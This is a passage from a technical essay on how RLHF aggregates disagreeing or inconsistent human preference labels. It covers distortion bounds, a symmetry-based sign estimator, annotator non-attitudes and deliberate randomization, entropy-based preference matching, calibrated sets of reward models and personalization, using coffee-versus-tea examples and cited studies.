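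The standard reward model can do worse than this. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and at most on the order of $k^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to exactly twice the expression above. At $k = 5$, collapse therefore achieves at least about a fifth of the attainable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a mixture of them that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. When there are only two responses, though, it also always gives the one the majority prefers.

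These limits for the standard fit assume that training can move the model any distance from its starting point. If the model must stay close to that point, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $k$. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns how the other two responses compare with that one, and can rank those two in the wrong order. This matters because the trained model can effectively choose only between those two.

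All of these are worst cases and do not estimate the loss on any real dataset. They show that the guarantee weakens as $k$ rises, so it is stronger when choices are noisier. Noise helps because a person who wavers reveals roughly how strong their preference is. In SPLIT nobody wavers, so the choices reveal only the direction of each person's preference, and there is no finite bound.

### A repair that assumes symmetry

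A method can do better if it assumes something about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, so for every person who likes coffee more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The normal distributions in Thurstone's model have this property.

Under that assumption, the majority on any pair reveals which response has the higher average utility. Write $d$ for the average gap in coffee's favour and $b$ for a person's deviation from it, as before. The expected share of labels for coffee is

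$$g(d) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(d+b)\big].$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, so is $g$. When $d = 0$, each person with deviation $b$ has a counterpart with deviation $-b$, and their choice probabilities, $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(-b)$, add up to 1, so the share is one half. So coffee wins more than half of the labels when $d$ is positive and fewer than half when $d$ is negative.

The standard fit can go wrong even when tastes are symmetrical, as in the example about accuracy and length, because it uses one set of weights to match the size of every split. The sign estimator fits only the order of the two responses given by the label, not the size of the gap between them. Using it means replacing one loss function in the usual training procedure. It learns more slowly, since its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

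Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used these probabilities to fit a list of weights for each simulated person, so the true average weights were known. Compared with the standard fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs on which the estimate favoured the wrong response fell from 12% to 8%. The estimator also did better than a method that used the identities of the simulated people to sort them into groups. It assumes that tastes are symmetrical, but it achieved these results even though the simulated tastes were not. However, a language model's guesses about 200 people may be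 more alike than the people themselves, or differ from them in other ways.

Tastes are not symmetrical around their average when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. If 60% of people value coffee 1 unit above tea and 40% value it 2 units below, coffee averages 0.2 units below tea. The coffee drinkers are 1.2 units above that average, and the tea drinkers are 1.8 below it. If everyone always picks the drink they value more, as in SPLIT, coffee still wins 60% of the labels, and the sign estimator picks it, as the standard fit does. The Pell Grant example follows the same pattern. The sign estimator can correct errors that come from forcing one set of weights onto many pairs, but it cannot recover how strongly people prefer an option, because the labels don't record it. A 60–40 split also doesn't show whether tastes are symmetrical.

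### Who loses when the average is right

A developer who knew the true average utility of each response still wouldn't know how that utility was distributed. An average of 0.60 for coffee could mean that everyone gets 0.60 from it, or that 60% of people get 1 and the rest get nothing. If the tea drinkers care twice as much, tea maximizes average utility, but 60% of people receive the drink they like less. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who cared about equality would prefer the first, and could not tell the two apart from one anonymous comparison per person.

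*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) separates the total loss from its distribution across people. It lists how the behaviour of the model that RLHF produces differs from that of the model that would maximize average utility. Weighting these changes by the population's average tastes gives the total loss, and weighting the same changes by one person's tastes gives that person's gain or loss. The total can therefore be close to zero when large individual gains and losses cancel out.

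A guarantee about the population's average does not carry over to groups within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used the ratings to measure utility. Under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mixture for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that could respond to group membership reduced this to 1.08.

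## What it means when one person answers inconsistently

Averaging a person's labels makes sense if the variation in their answers is error. But someone who picks coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday may have misread the question, hardly care which they get, want different drinks on different days, be splitting their answers on purpose, or have no opinion about drinks. The labels can look the same in all five cases, but the cases call for different training.

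### Lapses of attention and close calls

Suppose a person always prefers coffee, but stops paying attention on a fraction $\lambda$ of occasions and then picks at random. Half of the random picks are coffee, so the person chooses coffee with probability $1 - \lambda/2$. For inattention alone to lower that probability to 60%, the person would have to lapse on 80% of occasions.

Averaging handles rarer lapses well. If an attentive person would choose coffee 90% of the time, lapsing on 20% of occasions lowers this to 82%. The fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52, but coffee stays ahead. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) produced the same kind of error by randomly swapping labels in the HH data before training reward models. Swapping 10% of labels, which is equivalent to lapsing on 20% of occasions, lowered the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points.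 The gaps between scores shrank more. For the smaller of two models, they halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and for the larger, when 33% were.

Near-indifference seems just as harmless. Someone who values two drinks almost equally loses little with either, so a developer can serve whichever drink suits the people who do care. But labels do not separate strength of preference from noise, so a choice probability of 60% may reflect a small difference in value or a large one that is hard to judge. For example, someone choosing between two cancer treatments may waver for weeks although a great deal depends on the answer.

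Errors on close calls can also do more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its ranking on 40% of pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its ranking on only 23%. A bias that affects mainly close calls might do this much harm. Indifference would do less, because indifferent people's labels would split evenly instead of reversing.

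### Tastes that change with the occasion

A person who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening will also give inconsistent labels if the prompt doesn't mention the time. Suppose 60% of their requests come in the morning. A model that always suggests coffee is right 60% of the time, while one that uses the time of day is always right. This is like the SPLIT population, with occasions in place of people. Knowing who is asking doesn't help, so the developer needs to include the time in the prompt or have the model ask which drink the person wants.

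Thurstone's fluctuation $e_{it}$ can represent a change of taste or an error. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, draw this distinction between two families of economic models. In random utility models, people always choose what they prefer at that moment, but their preferences shift with mood, information or framing. In models of bounded rationality, preferences stay fixed and people sometimes fail to pick the better option.

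Both accounts can fit the same choice probability, but they differ in how well a model could serve the person. In the NOISE population, coffee has an average advantage of $d = 0.253$ on a scale where the fluctuation has a standard deviation of 1. If the fluctuation is error, the best policy is always to serve coffee, which is worth 0.253 more than always serving tea. If it is a real change of taste, a model that knew what the person wanted at each moment could do better. Its advantage over always serving tea would be

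$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D, 0)] = d\,\Phi(d) + \varphi(d) \approx 0.54,$$

where $D$ is the momentary difference in coffee's favour and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. That is over twice the value of always serving coffee. A model that cannot observe the person's mood should still serve coffee every time, so changing tastes are a reason to collect context, and they count against averaging only where the context is available.

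### Giving different answers on purpose

A person may also answer inconsistently because they want a mixture of the options. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in 2013 with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal probability, in tokens worth five cents. One lottery was clearly better in six of the ten questions, but not in the four hard ones. One hard question offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

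In the first part of the session, students saw each question three times in the same form, with other questions in between, and did not know it would be repeated. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after being told about the repeats in the instructions. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so students could not build a portfolio by spreading their choices. The table gives the share of students who did not choose the same lottery all three times.

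| Questions | Repeats spaced apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery clearly better | 0% to 6% per question | 0% to 6% per question |
| Neither clearly better | 39% to 51% per question | 33% to 48% per question |
| At least one question of either kind | 90% | 71% |

Lapses of attention should affect easy questions as often as hard ones, yet hardly anyone changed their answer on the easy ones. Their average of about 2% with spaced repeats corresponds to a lapse on roughly one answer in 80. (Annotators reading long responses for hours may well lapse more often than students who are choosing their own pay.)

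Closeness in value does not account for the pattern either. The share of mixed answers to the spaced repeats was 51%, the highest, on the hard question where the two lotteries paid the same on average. It was 48% on a hard question where the average payments differed by 7.25 tokens, and only 6% on an easy one where they differed by half a token. A later experiment, in Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), makes indifference look even less likely. It kept one option fixed while varying the other, and let people choose to randomize between them. Someone who is merely indifferent should stop randomizing as soon as one option improves, but most people randomized in most questions, across what the paper calls "very large" ranges of value.

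A change of mood could explain why 23% of students gave mixed answers only to the spaced repeats. But 61% gave mixed answers to both the spaced and the consecutive repeats, almost always only on hard questions. When the repeats were consecutive, they took a median of 7 seconds over a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of these students were randomizing deliberately, but note that this assumes tastes do not change between consecutive repeats.

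Of 52 students who gave mixed answers to questions repeated in a row, 41 said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. At least once in the first part, 29% of all students paid a token to let the computer flip a coin for them. The pattern also extends beyond small gambles. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students gave mixed answers to a single hard question asked three times in a row. So did 16 of 47 who chose between payments on different dates, and 24 of 57 who chose how to divide money with two strangers. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of such experiments, reports that people who want to randomize in one domain tend to want to in others.

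In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney disputes how much of this comes from a taste for mixtures. In an experiment designed to separate the explanations, most of the mixtures people chose came from ordinary stochastic choice, and few came from a preference for hedging or an inability to rank the options.

When people do want a mixture, a reward model cannot represent that preference. Suppose a cautious person judges drinks in two ways, perhaps by taste and by effect on sleep. Coffee scores 3 on one and 1 on the other, and tea scores 1 and 3. If this person values each option by its lower score, coffee and tea are each worth 1, but an even chance of either is worth 2, because it averages 2 on both. A reward model would give the mixture the average of its scores for the two drinks, so it can never rank the mixture above both. Collapse to a single drink therefore serves this person badly, however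 many labels the developer averages.

Annotators have less reason to hedge than the students did, because the response they choose usually doesn't affect them. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally good might still vote once for each out of fairness, and would presumably be satisfied with either.

### Answering without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political survey questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months earlier. Many of them seemed to have no stable attitude to report, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. This would explain why someone can choose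 one gamble over another and then rate the rejected gamble higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to preference labels and recommend treating them differently. A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values, so a developer should exclude it or give it less weight. Letting annotators answer that they are unsure would prevent some non-attitudes. A constructed preference is informative because it shows what the person cares about once a particular consideration comes to mind. Better questions, such as separate ones about accuracy and tone, might make it usable.

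Non-attitudes do little harm if people without an opinion are equally likely to choose either response, because this pulls the split towards 50–50 without changing the winner. But they may follow a cue such as length. Suppose 80% of annotators have no opinion and choose the longer response 70% of the time, while the other 20% all prefer the shorter one. The longer response gets 56% of the labels, although everyone with an opinion would reject it. Collecting more labels would not correct this result, and would make the developer more confident in it.

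The effects of random labels may not cancel out when a reward model trains on them. Wu swapped half of the HH labels at random, which left no information about which response people preferred. The trained model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people will justify a choice they did not make, but it does not show that they would choose differently a second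 time, because Wu did not ask anyone to choose again. Participants also had to remember the text to notice a swap, since the new page displayed only one response.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets of ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated chatbot responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

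Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to include repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, and is 55% in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix.

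The PluriHarms count includes many ratings that should differ. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three of the pairs make the same request in different words, but that in each of the other four, one prompt is more harmful. In one of those four, the milder prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The percentages in the appendix imply that in 106 of the 240 comparisons counted, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

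A stricter count leaves 78 comparisons, or 12%. In 47 of them, scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and in 31 the annotator rated the milder prompt over 15 points higher. The largest difference came from someone who gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The annotators as a group also rated the second wording 15 points lower on average, and adding more annotators will not average out a shift that many people share.

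In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and four (9%) as measurement artifacts, such as a high score for a response that only repeated the prompt. They judged the remaining case to be a real but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

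The 57% figure covers only repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among all repeated ratings, let alone all labels. It also depends on the researchers' judgment of which content people could have a preference about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. This pattern follows largely from the researchers' reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, though Ghafouri and colleagues take it as support for their categories. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical in the data.

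In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have seen the identical texts side by side rather than at different times. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model, which can produce the same text twice. One case is a long reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" during a discussion of slavery. A participant is more likely to have seen that reply twice on one screen than in two separate conversations. Different scores for identical texts side by side would still be odd, but they would not show that a preference had changed from one day to the next.

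Ratings can also vary without any change in preference. Raters never see the number they give on the slider, so they can't reproduce it, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise within each person. A bad mood that lowers every rating equally leaves comparisons unchanged, as does Thurstone's generous mood. Measuring how often a person's preferred response changes requires repeated pairwise choices.

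### Whether inconsistent annotators are wrong

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent annotators. For this they used a different measure. They took the variance of a person's harm ratings among prompts on the same theme and divided it by the variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from everything the person rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

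Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. To see whether this would affect decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of these majority judgments. In the appendix, however, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, so the published figure seems to be based on the sum of the two counts.

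Richer noise models could account for such patterns, for instance by giving each annotator a separate noise level and each item its own effect. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models are available, but argue that standard models treat noise as symmetrical around a true value, whereas the inconsistent annotators here lean towards permissive ratings. They also argue that a single noise distribution would blur the difference between an answer that contains no information and one that is informative for a particular wording.

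The second argument is stronger than the first. A model with separate parameters for each annotator's leniency and noise could allow the two to be correlated, but without further assumptions it could not show whether a noisy answer reflects any preference.

The permissive lean is also poor evidence that the inconsistent annotators are mistaken, because the ratio does not measure whether anyone would repeat a rating. Li and colleagues generated variants of each starting prompt that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, then selected mostly borderline ones. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, and rates other themes the same way. Another rates all five between 90 and 100 and most other themes low. The first annotator has a ratio near 1 and counts as inconsistent, while the second has a ratio far below 1. Removing the first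 would raise the average harm rating for self-harm and lose the person who distinguished mild prompts from severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. PluriHarms cannot show whether the annotators that filtering would remove are unreliable, because nobody rated the same prompt twice.

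## Producing responses in proportion to the split

Under collapse, the 40% of labels that favour tea have no effect on the answers, whereas under matching they affect the answers in proportion to their number. Xiao and colleagues showed how to train a model for matching by changing one term of the usual objective.

### Replacing the penalty with entropy

The usual objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the reference model. The policy that maximizes it gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For a 60–40 split in favor of coffee, training multiplies the reference model's odds on coffee by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is equally likely to suggest either drink, the trained model suggests coffee 60% of the time. With the same $\beta$, training raises a reference rate of 90% to 93%, and a rate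 of 10% to 14%. If the reference model is even but $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model suggests coffee 98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues drop the reference model and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. With two drinks, a score gap of $d$ and a probability $q$ of suggesting coffee, the objective is $qd - q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, apart from a constant. Its derivative, $d - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, is zero at $q = \sigma(d)$, which is 0.60 when $d = 0.41$. With more responses, the solution is

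$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}},$$

so the relative frequency of any two responses equals their fitted choice probability.

They also derive which other terms would have this effect. Let $R(\pi_i)$ be the term added to the score of response $i$. At the best policy, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Matching requires $r_i = \ln\pi_i$ plus a constant. Together these conditions give $(\pi R)' = -\ln\pi + c$, and integrating gives

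$$R(\pi) = -\ln\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects training, because $C_1$ and the average of $C_2/\pi$ over responses are the same for every policy. The entropy term is therefore the only real option, provided that the model can represent any distribution and training finds the optimum. Its weight must be exactly 1; halving it, for example, squares the odds and gives coffee 69% of the responses.

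*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that game-theoretic methods such as Nash learning cannot match preferences exactly if their payoff is a smooth function of the choice probabilities.

NOISE, SPLIT and MIXED all have a fitted gap of 0.41, so each produces a model that suggests coffee 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion. This restriction is necessary because a 40% vote for Jacob Zuma would otherwise make the model name him as president in 40% of its answers. But the restriction doesn't separate disagreement from noise, since the drinks prompt is a matter of taste in all three populations.

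### Matching in practice

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, directly on this objective, it stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They suggest this happened because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model may score these strings high enough that matching gives them some probability. Their remedy applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. In theory, responses above the threshold still appear in the right proportions.

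They tested this conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using 112,000 training examples from the HH data. For each of 12,500 test prompts, they generated two responses and compared the language model's relative probability of giving each with the reward model's choice probability. If the two matched perfectly, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them would be zero. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with the scores at their original scale ($\beta = 1$).

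| | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

This 29% reduction in divergence is the low end of the paper's headline range of 29% to 41%. The high end comes from OPT-1.3B at another setting. Across the two models and three scalings of the scores, the best threshold reduced divergence by 13% to 41%.

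A divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match, since even a model that always suggested coffee would have a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ on a 60–40 pair. One likely reason for the large divergence is that the probability of a text is a product over its words, so two texts of different lengths seldom have similar probabilities. Entropy also fell, which is odd because the new term was meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the threshold narrows the range of responses. The target throughout was the reward model, and the result can't be checked against human splits in HH because each prompt has only one labeller.

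A model that matches the preference split between texts perfectly may still not match people's opinions. Suppose the model can suggest coffee in one wording and tea in three, and each tea wording loses to the coffee wording 60–40. The formula gives coffee a weight of 1.5 and each tea wording a weight of 1, so the model suggests coffee only a third of the time. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate responses can change the total probability a policy gives an answer. To match people's views on coffee and tea, the developer would have to group the wordings first.

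### The cost when each person gets one answer

In SPLIT, count a person as satisfied if the model suggests the drink they prefer. A model that suggests coffee with probability $q$ satisfies

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

of people on average. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 60%. Matching satisfies 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%, because 60% of coffee drinkers get coffee and 40% of tea drinkers get tea. For a majority of size $p$, matching costs $(1-p)(2p-1)$. The cost is greatest at a 75–25 split, where satisfaction falls from 75% to 62.5%.

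No other random mixture would do better than the best single response, however many responses it includes and however much people care, because a mixture's average utility can't exceed that of the best response in it. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, each valuing a different one of two responses and placing no value on the other. Every mixture yields an average utility of one half, while a policy that uses each person's type to give them their favourite yields 1.

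However, a developer might not know which single response is best. If tea drinkers care twice as much as coffee drinkers, matching the split yields 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, between 0.60 for always suggesting coffee and 0.80 for always suggesting tea. Matching guarantees at least 40% of the best attainable average, however much each group values its preferred drink. Always suggesting coffee guarantees nothing, since coffee drinkers may hardly care. But an even coin flip guarantees 50%, so a developer who wanted to guard against not knowing how much each group cares would choose 50–50 and ignore the split.

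### Reasons to match anyway

Someone who objects to giving tea drinkers nothing can reject the average as the goal. Suppose each person's welfare is the logarithm of their chance of getting the drink they prefer. Total welfare per person is then

$$0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.6$. Matching is optimal here, and always suggesting coffee is the worst possible policy, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. (Apart from a factor of 100, this is the same function as the log-likelihood that the reward model maximizes for this pair.) The logarithm also makes intensity irrelevant. If tea is worth twice as much to tea drinkers, that adds $\ln 2$ to each tea drinker's welfare under every policy.

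The result depends on the second-choice drink being worth nothing. If it is worth half as much as the favourite, a coffee drinker's expected value is $(1+q)/2$ and a tea drinker's is $(2-q)/2$, and the best $q$ rises to 0.8. If it is worth two-thirds as much or more, always serving coffee is best under the logarithmic rule. Preference labels can't show how much the second choice is worth, because the zero of the score is arbitrary. The result also depends on the logarithm, which represents one degree of concern for people who do badly. If the second choice is worth nothing, replacing the logarithm with a square root, which represents a milder concern, gives 69% coffee, and a stronger concern moves the mixture towards 50–50.

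Matching also does well when each person sees more than one answer. With two independent samples, a coffee drinker has a $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ chance of seeing coffee at least once, and a tea drinker has a $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ chance of seeing tea. Overall, 76% of people see their preferred drink, compared with 60% if the model always suggests coffee. The best value of $q$ is 0.6 for two samples and about 0.55 for three.

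But the two samples don't need to be independent. A model that suggests coffee once and tea once satisfies 100% of people without giving them more to read. A "try again" button could also exclude whatever the person has just rejected. Matching is useful here only if the system can't remember or coordinate its answers, or if it must act on the first one, as when an assistant places the order.

Some developers may want a model to answer in proportion to the split. A model that simulates survey respondents should answer "coffee" 60% of the time, because its task is to reproduce the population's answers. Others may worry that if millions of people ask the same model for a drink and all hear "coffee", tea will become less familiar. In their paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues recommend proportional sampling for story writing, image generation and recommendations, where aligned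 models tend to repeat a few high-scoring responses.

In an ordinary conversation, representation and variety are both weak reasons to match the split. A person who asks once hears only one drink recommended and learns nothing about the other view, whereas an answer saying that most people prefer coffee but many like tea would tell everyone about the split. Variety is a good reason to avoid repetition, but it doesn't favour 60–40 over 50–50, and a writer who wants ten different plots has no use for six copies of the most popular one. On highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues themselves think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than matching the population.

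### When the minority labels are noise

All of these arguments depend on some people preferring tea, but in NOISE everyone leans towards coffee. We assume that labels for tea are errors. (Someone who deliberately varies their drink might welcome a mixture, but that doesn't depend on what other people prefer.) The table gives the share of people who receive the drink they lean towards at least once.

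| Policy | SPLIT | NOISE |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always coffee | 60% | 100% |
| One answer, matching | 52% | 60% |
| Two answers, always coffee | 60% | 100% |
| Two independent answers, matching | 76% | 84% |
| One answer of each kind | 100% | 100% |

When the model gives one answer, matching lowers the chance that a person gets the drink they prefer by 8 percentage points in SPLIT and 40 in NOISE. Logarithmic welfare favours matching in SPLIT but not in NOISE, where everyone's welfare is $\ln q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. NOISE also has no tea drinkers, so there is no need to hedge against their having strong preferences. Suggesting tea 40% of the time in NOISE represents nobody's opinion, and a survey simulator that did so would copy the respondents' mistakes.

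When a split reflects both disagreement between people and noise in individual choices, it is the wrong proportion to copy, even for a developer who accepts the case for matching. In the Thurstone model with a tenth of the variance between people, 79% of people lean towards coffee although the labels split 60–40. Always suggesting coffee gives 79% of people the drink they lean towards, while suggesting it 60% of the time to match the labels gives 56% of them that drink. The logarithmic rule would recommend coffee 79% of the time, because it depends on how many people lean each way and not on how many labels each drink receives.

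Saravanan and colleagues propose a remedy for each source of disagreement. They would average away noise, personalize where disagreement persists, and ask a further question where a forced choice hides the fact that some people have no preference. None of these remedies involves producing responses in proportion to the split.

### Matching people instead of labels

Halpern and colleagues take people as the unit in their definition of pairwise calibration. They assume that each annotator has a fixed preference between any two responses, and they replace the single reward model with several, each with a weight. Each reward model votes for whichever response it scores higher. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $j$, and $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer A, the set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ when

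$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] - p^*\Big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. In SPLIT, one reward model that favours coffee, with weight 0.6, and one that favours tea, with weight 0.4, are perfectly calibrated. The developer then trains a separate language model on each.

The snack experiment with KitKat, M&M's and fruit snacks shows how several reward models can represent preferences better than one. If each pair is equally common in the data, preference matching with a single Bradley–Terry score per snack recommends KitKat 57% of the time, fruit snacks 23% and M&M's 20%. The share for M&M's is too high, because only 16% of choices favoured it over KitKat, so at most 16% of people can rank it first if they choose consistently. Four reward models with the rankings and weights of Si's population reproduce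 the observed proportions for all three pairs exactly. Sampling one of these models and recommending its highest-scoring snack gives KitKat 61% of the time, fruit snacks 39% and M&M's never.

Other populations would fit the same three proportions, including one in which 16% of people rank M&M's first. Halpern and colleagues accept that no method can recover the true mixture of preferences from pairwise shares, and look for any calibrated set of reward models. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) starts from the set of populations consistent with the comparisons and aims for a policy proportional to the population of evaluators. It also offers a way to balance proportionality against choosing the response that beats every other head to head.

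A calibrated set can be small. Drawing $k$ people at random and weighting their reward functions equally gives an expected squared error of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, so 25 people are enough to keep the expected error at or below 0.01. The developer can't observe anyone's full reward function, though, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exactly known shares. They therefore build the set greedily, fitting each new reward model to the remaining error and then adjusting all the weights. They also prove that removing the reward models that differ most from the population's preferences need not worsen calibration much, which matters if some of them give high rewards to responses that most people would firmly reject.

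They tested the method with up to eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several judgments per pair. Three of the datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, used human annotators, and the fourth used scores from other models. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single reward model that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six.

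This is an easy standard to beat, because a single model that votes with the majority has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, whereas an ordinary reward model with a score gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error. The experiment therefore shows that several reward models reproduce splits better than a majority vote, but not that they do so better than Bradley–Terry probabilities. The advantage of using several reward models is that each ranks all responses consistently and can therefore train a model with a coherent point of view. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed noticeably, though different rankings do not necessarily correspond to different groups of people.

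Calibration also does not determine how to use the resulting language models. Picking one at random for each request again yields 52% in SPLIT. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing a response from each, merging the responses into one statement, or choosing the model that best fits a preference the user has declared. In SPLIT, showing both drinks or following a declared preference satisfies everyone.

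The definition of calibration concerns people, but the training data consist of labels. Halpern and colleagues estimate $p^*$ by the share of annotators who chose A, which is a fair estimate only if each would choose the same way again. In NOISE, their method would give a weight of 0.4 to a reward model that scores tea higher, although no annotator leans towards tea. In the Thurstone population where 21% of people lean towards tea, that model would still get 0.4. More annotators per pair would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. To remove the bias, a developer would have to know how often the people who chose tea would choose it again.

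## Fitting responses to each person

The simplest way to personalize is to keep one past label per person and serve the drink that person chose. Compared with always suggesting coffee, this raises the share of people who get the drink they lean towards from 60% to 100% in SPLIT, but lowers it from 100% to 60% in NOISE. In MIXED, 51% of people lean towards coffee and chose it, and 31% lean towards tea and chose it, so 82% get the drink they lean towards.

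The Thurstone populations, which all split 60–40, show how much persistent disagreement there must be before the rule helps. The table gives the share of people who receive the drink they lean towards.

| Share of variance that lies between people | Always coffee | Follow one past label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NOISE) | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 76% |
| 1 (SPLIT) | 60% | 100% |

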